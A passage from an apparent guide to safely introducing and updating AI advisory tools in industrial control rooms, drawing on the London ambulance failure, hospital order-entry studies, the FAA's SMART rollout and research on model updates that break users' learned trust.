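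On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to a mixed method. Staff took calls on the computer, printed the details and chose the ambulances themselves. This worked reasonably well for a week, but shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the computer slowed down and froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out and never released it. The backup server did not take over, and staff returned to paper.

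Newspapers claimed that 20 or 30 people might have died because ambulances came late, a figure that the inquiry did not confirm. The inquiry found that the computer had mostly worked as designed on the first two days, so it had not failed in a technical sense. But the design had fatal flaws, and neither the system nor its users were ready. The inquiry recommended introducing any replacement step by step.

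If one area had changed over while the other two stayed on paper, staff would probably have discovered the same vicious circle with far fewer patients affected, although the ambulance positions would still have been inaccurate. Going back to paper worked partly because everyone had used it so recently. After a year of automatic dispatch, staff would have been much less practised at it.

### Who takes over from the builders

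Project handover often comes soon after launch. By then the plant needs a name, and not just a department, for each of three responsibilities.

Someone has to answer operators' questions at night. At 2:40 a.m., the tool might recommend much less steam than the operator would use. If the supplier's help desk doesn't open until eight, she will have to guess whether the tool is right or switch it off. The plant could train each shift supervisor to answer common questions and have an engineer on call who must ring back within 15 minutes. The operator should be able to return to manual control without waiting for that call. Questions from nights and weekends also show what the training left out.

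Known faults need an owner as well. In London, the software supplier was so willing to help that it sometimes made changes directly for users, bypassing the official fault procedure. A plant should keep one list with a person and a date against each fault. Operators have to be able to use each entry at the console, so it should say "after midnight, check the date of the last sample" rather than "timestamp parsing error in laboratory feed". The owner should also count the faults that operators have to work around, because ten small workarounds may each be harmless but together be too many for one person to remember on a night shift.

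The authority needed to stop the tool should depend on how much of its use is being stopped. An operator should be able to switch it off on her own column at once, without asking. A shift supervisor should be able to withdraw it from the unit until morning, and one named operations manager, whose bonus and reputation do not depend on the launch date, should be able to halt the whole rollout. Restarting should require a written reason and the agreement of someone who will work with the tool.

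A good test of the handover is to have plant staff answer every question for a month while the builders watch. If the builders still have to step in every week, the plant isn't ready to run the tool without them. The plant's budget also has to cover the on-call engineer after the project closes.

### The hospital order-entry dispute

The best-known argument over a rapid introduction concerns software that lets doctors enter prescriptions and other orders on a computer instead of on paper. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied a children's hospital in Pittsburgh that introduced such a system throughout the building in six days. They followed children transferred from other hospitals. Of the 1,394 admitted in the 13 months before the change, 39 died. Of the 548 admitted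 in the five months after it, 36 died. At the earlier rate, about 15 deaths would have been expected.

After adjustment for other factors, including how ill the children were, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). Han and colleagues described several ways the system might have delayed treatment. Staff could no longer enter orders before a child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took longer than writing it by hand. The hospital had also moved medicines from the wards to a central pharmacy, and doctors and nurses spent more time at computers and less at the bedside.

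Two later studies at other children's hospitals did not find this increase: *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006), from Seattle, and *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Longhurst, Parast and colleagues, 2010), from Stanford.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
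|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All inpatients |
| Time after the change | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths before and after | 2.80% and 6.57% of patients | 4.22% and 3.46% of patients | 1.01 and 0.72 per 100 discharges |
| Finding | Significant increase | No significant change | Significant decrease |

The contrast shows that order-entry software does not always increase deaths. It also suggests that how the software is introduced matters, because Seattle used the same supplier's software as Pittsburgh but had prepared standard order sets for intensive care in advance. However, none of the studies compared a fast introduction with a slow one. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they organised work, and the later ones could learn from Pittsburgh's experience.

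Each study also compared one period with another, so other changes between the periods could have affected the result. The five months after the change in Pittsburgh spanned a winter, and Stanford made other improvements to care during its study. The harm in Pittsburgh and the benefit at Stanford may therefore have been smaller than the results suggest.

Even if the Pittsburgh system caused deaths, the speed of the rollout may not have been the main reason. A rule against entering orders before a child arrives would delay treatment whether the hospital introduced it in six days or six months. A pilot on one ward might have exposed the delay early enough to change the rule. This is a good argument for introducing a system in stages, but it's an inference from the case, and the studies didn't measure it. The studies also looked at patients' deaths after the introduction of ordinary software,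 not AI, and none of them tested how staff coped when the computer failed.

### The FAA's rollout of SMART

The FAA is still rolling out SMART, a machine-learning tool for planning air traffic. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, airline schedules and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will become congested. Specialists near Washington study its output and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes the recommendations to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

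The plan was cautious at first. In June 2026, an FAA adviser described a "bounded introduction" in September, limited to aircraft at 24,000 feet and above. The agency had not yet announced a supplier or defined key functions, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). That month, the FAA awarded the start-up Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The contract covers SMART and a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, that will replace the FAA's ageing traffic-flow software.

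Limited use of SMART began on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, "We slow roll this", and FedScoop reports that he thought passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas. On 10 November, the FAA expanded SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which direct high-altitude traffic across the country. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, 24 House Democrats said in a letter of 24 November that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period.

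### What the critics say

WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in September that it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not judge its effect on controllers. The union was complaining about being left out, or at least keeping its distance, but it did not condemn the tool. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that the union's president had spoken favourably in April about the idea of managing traffic before the day begins.

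On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had explained its decisions. They wrote that frontline aviation safety workers heard about the launch "mere days in advance or not at all" (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They requested results from tests in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked who had approved the launch, whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and how the FAA recorded overrides. Federal guidance on high-impact AI requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment, and operator training, and the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had applied it to SMART.

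Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and training. They also questioned the decision to start in the crowded airspace around Washington instead of somewhere simpler.

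In the November letter, US lawmakers called the expansion sudden and the system "largely untested", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They asked what data had justified the expansion and how air traffic control would stay reliable during a SMART outage. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. If true, this would be serious for any staged rollout, which depends on staff reporting problems.

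### What the FAA says

The FAA's main reply is that SMART advises people who plan traffic and does not keep aircraft apart. Controllers still do that with separate systems. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the agency as saying that its staff review every recommendation and that local managers can refuse any of them. The tool works alongside the existing traffic-management systems.

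Officials also deny skipping preparation. They say phased operational testing, employee training and assessments took place before SMART expanded beyond Washington, as Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* A dedicated centre, staffed around the clock, reviews SMART's recommendations. SMART uses predictive AI, not the generative kind that writes text, so the lawmakers' fear that it might "hallucinate" information is slightly misplaced, although a predictive model can still be wrong.

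FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the expansion before a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk, he said that airlines and others had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital region, and that the FAA was validating it with them. It had also assigned a safety officer to the project. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it.

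The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the first 50 days, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each.

It has also ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. That day, officials had not yet excluded a link, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats press Trump administration for answers* (2026), though the tool's maker denied one. The FAA later traced the failure to its telecommunications network, and *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) gives its explanation that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Boston 25 News' *Senate Democrats demand clear-cut answers on what caused grounding of planes* reports that a new router in Arkansas set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed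 25-year-old routers elsewhere and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres.

### How well the rollout was staged

The two accounts of training may both be true. The FAA could have trained the specialists who use SMART every day while telling controllers very little, since controllers don't operate it. The lawmakers' complaint also concerns the September launch, whereas the officials were describing what happened before the November expansion. A list of who received what training, and when, would resolve most of the disagreement.

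SMART's separation from controllers' systems is a substantial safeguard. If SMART stops, controllers can still see and direct aircraft, and planners can use the older traffic-flow software. But a wrong forecast could still affect controllers indirectly if it led planners to send too many flights through one piece of airspace, increasing the workload there at short notice. Several people review each recommendation, but each may assume that someone else has checked it. At the hearing, Representative Rick Larsen said that aviation labour groups contradicted the FAA's claim that controllers' procedures had not changed. The fallback will change when the new traffic-flow system replaces the older software, so planners should rehearse working without SMART before then.

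The published results measure savings, not errors. The FAA has not said how many recommendations staff rejected, how many were wrong, or how planners responded to the wrong ones. Even if all 180 reroutes had been harmless and independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful ones would still be about 1.7%. The 50 days ran from late September to early November and missed the summer thunderstorms that disrupt so much air traffic.

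The FAA expanded SMART from one region to the whole country in a single step, giving up the chance to learn from a second and third region first. It may have had good reasons, since a planning tool is more useful when it covers whole routes. But Bedford did not name any benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked him which ones had shown that SMART was ready to expand. This is the weakest part of the FAA's case, because without a standard set beforehand, nobody outside the agency can tell whether SMART passed its validation or the FAA cut the validation short.

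No public evidence shows that SMART has made anyone worse at handling a failure, and no published measurement shows that it hasn't. Neither a GAO audit nor a written FAA reply to the lawmakers' questions appears to have been published since the hearing.

The router replacement did not involve AI, but it may offer a clearer lesson about stopping a rollout. According to Bedford, as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), a contractor's technician forced the router installation through on his second attempt, after the first had failed. Bedford said the equipment might have been flawed, and Senate Democrats objected that the FAA still had not established why it failed. They believed the contractor had installed only about 400 of more than 3,600 routers, and they wanted it to stop until the cause was known. A rule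 requiring a second person's approval to retry a failed installation might have led someone to ask about the cause sooner.

### When to pause, withdraw or expand

The plant should set its own rules before the pilot starts, as it did for the trial. A pause means that no new units get the tool while existing users continue. A restriction lets the tool advise but not control. Withdrawal means switching it off and using the fallback. Rules for the column might look like this:

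| Measure | How the plant counts it | Pause expansion if | Restrict or withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Wrong recommendations that operators followed, found by comparison with later laboratory results | There are five in a month, when two is usual | Any of them would have caused harm without another safeguard |
| Acceptance without checking | Share of recommendations accepted without looking at an independent reading | The share is double that in the pilot | Operators accept most recommendations unchecked |
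| Overrides | Share of recommendations rejected, with reasons | The share is less than half or more than double that in the pilot | Operators reject most advice in some condition, such as after a change of feed |
| Workload | Short ratings in the worst hour, and essential tasks finished late | An essential task is late twice in a month | The tool causes an operator to drop an essential task |
| Fallback drills | Time an ordinary night crew needs to take over | The slowest crew uses more than 80% of the time available | Any crew runs out of time |

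These thresholds are examples, since no study cited here establishes the right ones. A plant can start with figures from its own pilot and adjust them, but it should not loosen a threshold just after reaching it.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the tool gives 200 recommendations in a month, of which 20 are wrong, and operators reject 24. Six months later, they reject only 10. This may be sensible if the tool has improved and now makes 8 errors a month, but if it still makes 20, operators must be following at least 10 wrong recommendations. The plant therefore has to find out which recommendations were wrong, including those nobody questioned at the time.

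Acceptance without checking is hard to measure too. A log may show that an operator accepted advice within five seconds without opening another display, even though she had looked at the temperatures a minute earlier. Someone should sit with operators for a few shifts to see what the log doesn't record. Operators who know the plant counts clicks may also open the display without reading it, so the measure is better used to start conversations with operators than to set them personal targets.

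Monthly counts of missed errors go up and down by chance. If operators follow an average of two wrong recommendations a month, and these occur independently, the number in any month roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = *e*<sup>−2</sup>2<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!

There is then about a 5% chance of five or more in a month even if nothing has changed, and a 48% chance of at least one such month in a year. If the true average rises to six, the rule has a 71% chance of detecting this in the first month. Raising the threshold from five to six reduces the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 18%, but also reduces the chance of detecting the rise in its first month to 55%. A lower threshold makes sense for a pause, because a pause causes little disruption. Withdrawal disrupts everyone's work, so it should require stronger evidence or a single dangerous event.

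Errors that cause real harm may be too rare to count. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons that aren't there into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. A plant can similarly use false forecasts in its regular simulator sessions and report the results beside the figures from service. It should not show them on a live console, where an operator might act on one.

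Withdrawing a tool is itself risky, especially if operators have relied on it for months. Unless the danger is immediate, the plant should switch it off during steady running, with a second operator present and the laboratory open. Operators should record in the shift log that the tool is off and why, so that nobody on the next crew turns it back on. Before restarting the tool, the plant should identify the cause and test the remedy on the case that went wrong. It should then restart at the last stage that worked.

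Besides the absence of a trigger, expansion should require that the current units have gone through an agreed number of difficult cases, that the next unit's night crew has passed its own fallback drill, and that the on-call engineer has time for more questions. If the supplier wants to release a new version in the same week as an expansion, the plant should do only one of the two, because otherwise it won't know which change caused a problem.

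## Handling updates that change the tool's behaviour

An update may change when a tool errs, so integration can become incomplete again even after the tool has passed its trial and works well in every unit. The operators' mental model, the training examples and the trial results then describe the old version. Plants find it hard to control updates alone because the supplier often decides what changes and when.

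### What counts as an update

For an operator, an update is anything someone does to the tool or its inputs that could change its output. Suppose the plant has also bought an assistant that answers questions about procedures. The supplier built it on a base model, a general-purpose language model that another company trains and runs. The column tool and the assistant could change in these ways:

| Change | Example | What may be different for the operator |
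|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The supplier adds last winter's data to the column tool | Forecasts improve in cold weather and get worse somewhere else |
| Replaced base model | The assistant moves to a newer language model | Answers differ in content or format, or the assistant declines to answer |
| Changed prompt | An engineer instructs the assistant to be brief | Answers leave out a warning they used to include |
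| Changed threshold | The column tool raises an alert at 1% impurity instead of 0.5% | Fewer false alerts, but less time to act |
| New data feed | The column tool starts reading an online analyser | Forecasts depend on an instrument that nobody used to check |
| Retired version | A supplier stops running the old version | The plant has to change by a date it did not choose |

The person making the change may think it too small to mention, but a small code change froze London's ambulance system in 1992.

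Drift is a different problem, in which the world changes while the model stays the same. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the mismatch between training data and live data "dataset shift". In his medical examples, a hospital replaces its records software, wealthier patients move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to seek tests. On the column, a new source of feed could cause the same mismatch.

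Going back to the old version undoes a bad update, but it doesn't cure drift, because the old version faces the same changed world. An engineer can tell the two apart by running both versions on the same two sets of cases:

| Share of forecasts that were right | Last year's cases | This month's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 84% |
| New version | 91% | 90% |

In this invented example, the old version does much worse on recent cases, so the process has drifted and the update has recovered most of the lost performance. If the old version had scored 92% on this month's cases and the new one 84%, the update would have caused the drop. This month's score for the version in service is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

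Updating is the usual remedy for drift, so a plant can't simply refuse all updates. Hatherley describes three approaches. Conventional updating fixes problems when users or occasional audits find them. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring but still changes the model in separate steps, while continuous updating keeps feeding new data back into the model. Dynamic updating probably suits a control room best. With continuous updating, the plant has no fixed version to test or train operators on. Two copies that learn from different columns will also become different, so an operator who moves between columns could get different advice for the same readings.

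### A better tool and a worse team

An update that makes an AI tool more accurate can still lead its users to make worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who made decisions with an AI adviser and learned from experience when to rely on it. The researchers then replaced the adviser with a more accurate version. When the new version erred in situations where the old one had been reliable, the team did worse than before. Hatherley describes the drop as precipitous, although teams recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. The participants were not control-room operators, but the experiment isolated the effect of updating an AI tool, which most of the evidence on automation cannot do.

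Their compatibility score is the measure introduced earlier, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

Suppose version 1 of the column tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. The operator has learned to recognise and correct the other ten, so together they get all 100 right. Version 2 is right in 94 cases, made up of 85 of the original 90 and nine of the old ten. Its compatibility is therefore 85/90, or 94.4%. If the operator still checks only the old ten, she corrects the one remaining error there but accepts the five new errors among the other 90. The team falls from 100 correct to 95, although the tool alone has improved from 90 to 94.

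This assumes that both versions face the same 100 cases, that she can recognise the old ten before she knows the result, that her checks always succeed, and that she never checks anything else. Under these assumptions, if *a* is the old version's accuracy and *C* the compatibility, the team's accuracy just after the update is

1 − *a*(1 − *C*).

The formula does not include the new version's accuracy because the operator was already correcting every error that the update fixes.

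Changing the assumptions about the operator changes the result. The last column of this table adds an alternative version 2, which is right in only 92 cases but makes just one new error:

| What the operator does | Version 1 | Version 2 | Alternative version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| Checks the old ten and corrects every error | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Checks the old ten and corrects 80% of errors | 98 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
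| Checks all 100 and corrects every error | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The update helps an operator who never checked anything but hurts one who had learned the tool's weaknesses. Checking all 100 cases would protect her, but it would take ten times as many checks.

Bansal and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that it does not produce compatible updates. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for its errors. They added a second penalty for new errors, so that the model minimises

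*L* + λ*D*,

where *L* is the usual penalty over all cases, *D* is the penalty over the cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight the second one has. With λ at zero, this is ordinary retraining. Raising λ discourages new errors, usually at some cost in overall accuracy, as in the alternative version 2. The best setting depends on how much the operators already correct and how quickly they can learn something new.

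A later paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored compatibility to each user's history. This produced better trade-offs on average, but the gains varied widely between users. Such tailoring would also be awkward in a control room, because colleagues who share a console need the same understanding of when the tool errs.

The score counts every case equally, which is a weakness in a safety measure. A new error in steady running may waste a little steam, while one during a pump failure could be dangerous. New errors also do less harm where operators check anyway. Plant staff should therefore read the list of new errors as well as the score.

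### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

Language models have exposed many more people to this problem. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ChatGPT then used. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but in June GPT-4 mostly gave only an answer, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

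Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed some readers' conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that a model's behaviour can change while its underlying ability stays the same. The first version of the study, they pointed out, had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

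With 500 primes and 500 composites, the revised study still shows a fall in accuracy. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many would have been even or ended in five, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot easy composites but not hard ones. The June version's 51% is about what answering "composite" every time would score. Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

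The results for computer code show most clearly why behaviour matters. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs worked, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The newer model wrote better code, but software that expected bare code would still have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change like this can break people's working methods even if the model keeps its ability.

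GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Given these figures, between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers must have gone from right to wrong, which puts compatibility (the share of previously right answers that stayed right) between about 91% and 95%. Some of those changes may have been random, since a language model does not always give the same answer twice.

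### Later versions of language models

These 2023 models are long out of date, but their successors have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. They changed only the model and kept the same two prompts. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model rate the passage against a list of questions.

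They describe their regression rates as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but the figures are consistent only as shares of all judgements. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1, for example, turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, and moving back would do the same to 21.8%. The difference of about 15 points matches the difference in the two models' overall accuracy, as expected if both rates are shares of all judgements. The compatibility scores below are therefore approximations, calculated from the reported rates and the average accuracy on the study's two test sets.

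| Update | Prompt | Accuracy before and after | Right to wrong, share of all judgements | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct grade | 58% and 37% | 28.0% | 52% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | List of questions | 45% and 48% | 11.5% | 74% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Direct grade | 23% and 38% | 6.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct grade | 53% and 58% | 5.7% | 89% |
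| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Direct grade | 48% and 49% | 2.3% | 95% |

The same change of model made one prompt much less accurate and the other slightly more accurate, so a supplier's general benchmark is a poor guide to how an update will affect a particular tool. Even the mildest update here turned about one in 20 correct judgements into errors, which is close to the rate in the worked example. With the list of questions, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate overall than its predecessor but got about a quarter of its predecessor's correct judgements wrong.

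Grading search results is very different from running a column. The study also counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the human grade by even one point, which makes regressions look more common than they would on a yes-or-no task. The researchers did repeat the Gemini Flash tests three times on one of the two sets and found almost no variation in accuracy, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between those versions.

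It would help if a tool could flag the new errors it makes after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that could predict these errors, mainly in five pairs of small open models. The newer model in each pair was between 4 and 20 percentage points more accurate on average, but it failed some questions that the older one had answered correctly. For instance, one newer model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale.

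The most obvious signal that an update has introduced an error is the new model's low confidence in its answer. On one multiple-choice test, among questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident in a new error than in another answer 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But plant staff using the tool don't yet know which answers the old version would have got right, and across all the questions the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. Other signals worked better for programming and harder mathematics, but none worked best everywhere.

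New errors also appeared on questions that had not been difficult for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted new errors fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but poorly on some programming tests. Operators therefore can't assume that an update will go wrong only in cases that were already doubtful.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of about three problems on a 164-problem programming test (1.8 percentage points). In the other two, the correct answers lost by going back largely cancelled out the errors avoided.

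### Whether people notice a harmful update

Operators are also unlikely to spot a harmful update for themselves if they expect new versions to be better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a computer agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Over five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected its moves and received an updated version. One group got only a notice of the update. The others saw the old and new versions play side by side on the board where they had just made corrections, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

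Participants tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told the groups comparing versions that an update could make the agent worse. Participants who saw the most different board were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. They also judged more accurately what the agent could do on other boards.

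People may be more inclined to trust an update that came from their own corrections than one from a supplier, and a game with lava is much simpler than a distillation column. Still, the method is easy to copy. The trainer can show operators the five feed changes where the two versions' forecasts differed most, along with the laboratory results, instead of telling them that version 2 is "more accurate".

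Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a tool. He considers several remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions, and finds limits to each. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't test any of the remedies. An operator can manage without knowing why the tool changed if someone tells her where it now makes errors and how to check for them.

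### A procedure for each update

The plant can use the same seven steps for every update and spend more time on those that could do more harm.

1. Classify the change by what it could do to the output and to the operator's job. The number of lines of code that someone edited is a poor guide. An unannounced change by a supplier belongs in the most serious class until replay shows otherwise.
2. Replay old cases through both versions, including bad sensors, changes of feed and past failures.
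3. List the new errors in terms that operators can use, such as "after a change from tank 4, the forecast now reads too high".
4. Brief every crew before its first shift with the new version. Retrain them on the simulator if the new errors fall where they don't normally check, or if the update changes the modes or the way to switch the tool off.
5. Shadow-run the new version on live data until it has met an agreed number of difficult cases.
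6. Keep the old version ready, with its prompts, thresholds and data settings, and practise going back to it.
7. Log the version beside every recommendation, and show it on the display.

If the update changes the operator's job, the plant should also repeat the affected parts of the crew trial.

Overall compatibility can hide a problem in one condition, so the replay needs separate results for each. Suppose the old version was right in 540 stored cases, and the new one is right in 520 of them:

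| Condition | Old version right | New version also right | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Hour after a change of feed | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Total | 540 | 520 | 96% |

The total looks good, but the forecast would now be wrong in a quarter of the cases where operators have learned to trust it after a change of feed.

The supplier should not have trained the new version on the replay cases, because a model usually does better on examples it was trained on. The plant can prevent this by setting some cases aside and never sending them to the supplier. If the tool is a language model, the plant should ask each question several times and count it as passed only if every answer is acceptable. The plant should also test the software that reads the answers, since a change in their format can break that software.

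The comparison should include the version that operators last trained on as well as the one just before the update. If five successive updates are each 98% compatible with the version before and lose different cases, only about 90% of the cases that were originally correct remain correct. Each update could pass the compatibility limit while the operators' training gradually went out of date.

During the first weeks after the update, the old version can keep running in the background, and the display can mark any case where the two versions disagree. This marks every new error, because a new error is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the worked example, the versions would disagree on 14 cases, of which five are new errors and nine are corrections. The operator could check those and the one old error that remains, which makes 15 cases instead of 100. For a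 purity forecast, the plant has to choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement. The marks also become less reliable as the process drifts away from what the old version learned.

Going back to the old version also changes the tool's behaviour, and operators may have stopped checking the cases that the new version had fixed. The plant should therefore brief them again and record in the shift log when the version changed.

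The log also helps engineers interpret the other measurements. If missed errors double in March, an engineer needs to know whether the increase began with the new version on the 9th or the new feed on the 20th. Without version numbers, she may blame the wrong change.

### When the supplier retires a version

A plant that runs a model on its own computers can usually keep the old version as long as its licence allows, but if the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier decides whether to keep it. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept dated versions of its models for only a few months and required developers to switch to newer ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways.

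New versions can also arrive faster than a plant can test them. Yu and colleagues note that four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, came out within three and a half months in 2026. If the whole procedure takes ten weeks, the plant will have to skip some versions, so each update it does install will bring a larger change.

The contract should therefore guarantee notice of any change, a version that stays the same until the plant agrees to move, and a period when both versions are available. That period has to be longer than the plant's change procedure. If the procedure takes ten weeks and the supplier allows six, the plant will either skip steps or spend four weeks without the tool. Running without it is acceptable if the fallback is in good order, and the plant can use that time as a planned drill.

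### Delaying an update or living with a known fault

Testing an update takes time, and the old version's faults remain until the update is installed. Whether to wait depends on how well operators handle those faults. Suppose a known fault in the column tool produces four wrong recommendations a month. An update would remove it but introduce two new errors a month, which nobody has identified yet. Operators would catch 20% of the new errors without a briefing and 90% with one.

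| Choice | Wrong recommendations followed in a month |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version, operators catch 90% of its errors | 0.4 |
| Keep the old version, operators catch 20% of its errors | 3.2 |
| Update at once, without a briefing | 1.6 |
| Update after testing and a briefing | 0.2 |

If operators know the fault well, a month's delay does little harm, and updating at once would do four times as much. If they usually miss the fault, updating at once is better. The plant will have only a rough idea of these rates beforehand, especially for the new errors, so the comparison is more useful for deciding what to find out than for its exact result.

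There is often a third choice. If the fault occurs only after a change of feed, the plant can switch the tool to advice only, or turn it off, for the hour after each change until testing is complete. This adds some work at a busy time, so the plant may need a second operator.

Security repairs are harder to postpone, because attackers may learn of the weakness. The plant should ask the supplier to release them separately from changes to the model, so that it can install them without changing the tool's forecasts. If the supplier can't separate them, the plant can replay its most dangerous cases the same day, brief the crew on shift, roster an extra operator and complete the remaining steps later. Someone should record which steps are outstanding and when they are due, so that the emergency procedure doesn't become routine.

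### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device regulators have faced the same choice between freezing a model and letting it change without review. In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

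A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

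A plant could ask for something similar when it buys a tool. The supplier would list the changes it expects to make over two years, the tests each must pass and the notice it will give. The plant would agree in advance which changes need only a briefing and which need a new crew trial. These terms are easier to negotiate before signing the contract than a week before an update.

The comparison is limited because the FDA can refuse to authorise a device, while a plant may be a small customer with little influence over a large supplier. The plans also focus on whether the device stays safe and effective. They cover what the manufacturer tells users about an update, but telling a radiologist that a model has changed does not ensure that she has adjusted to its new errors. An update could meet every accuracy target in its plan and still have low compatibility, so a plant that copies the format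 should add a limit on new errors in each condition and require crews to practise on those errors before the release.
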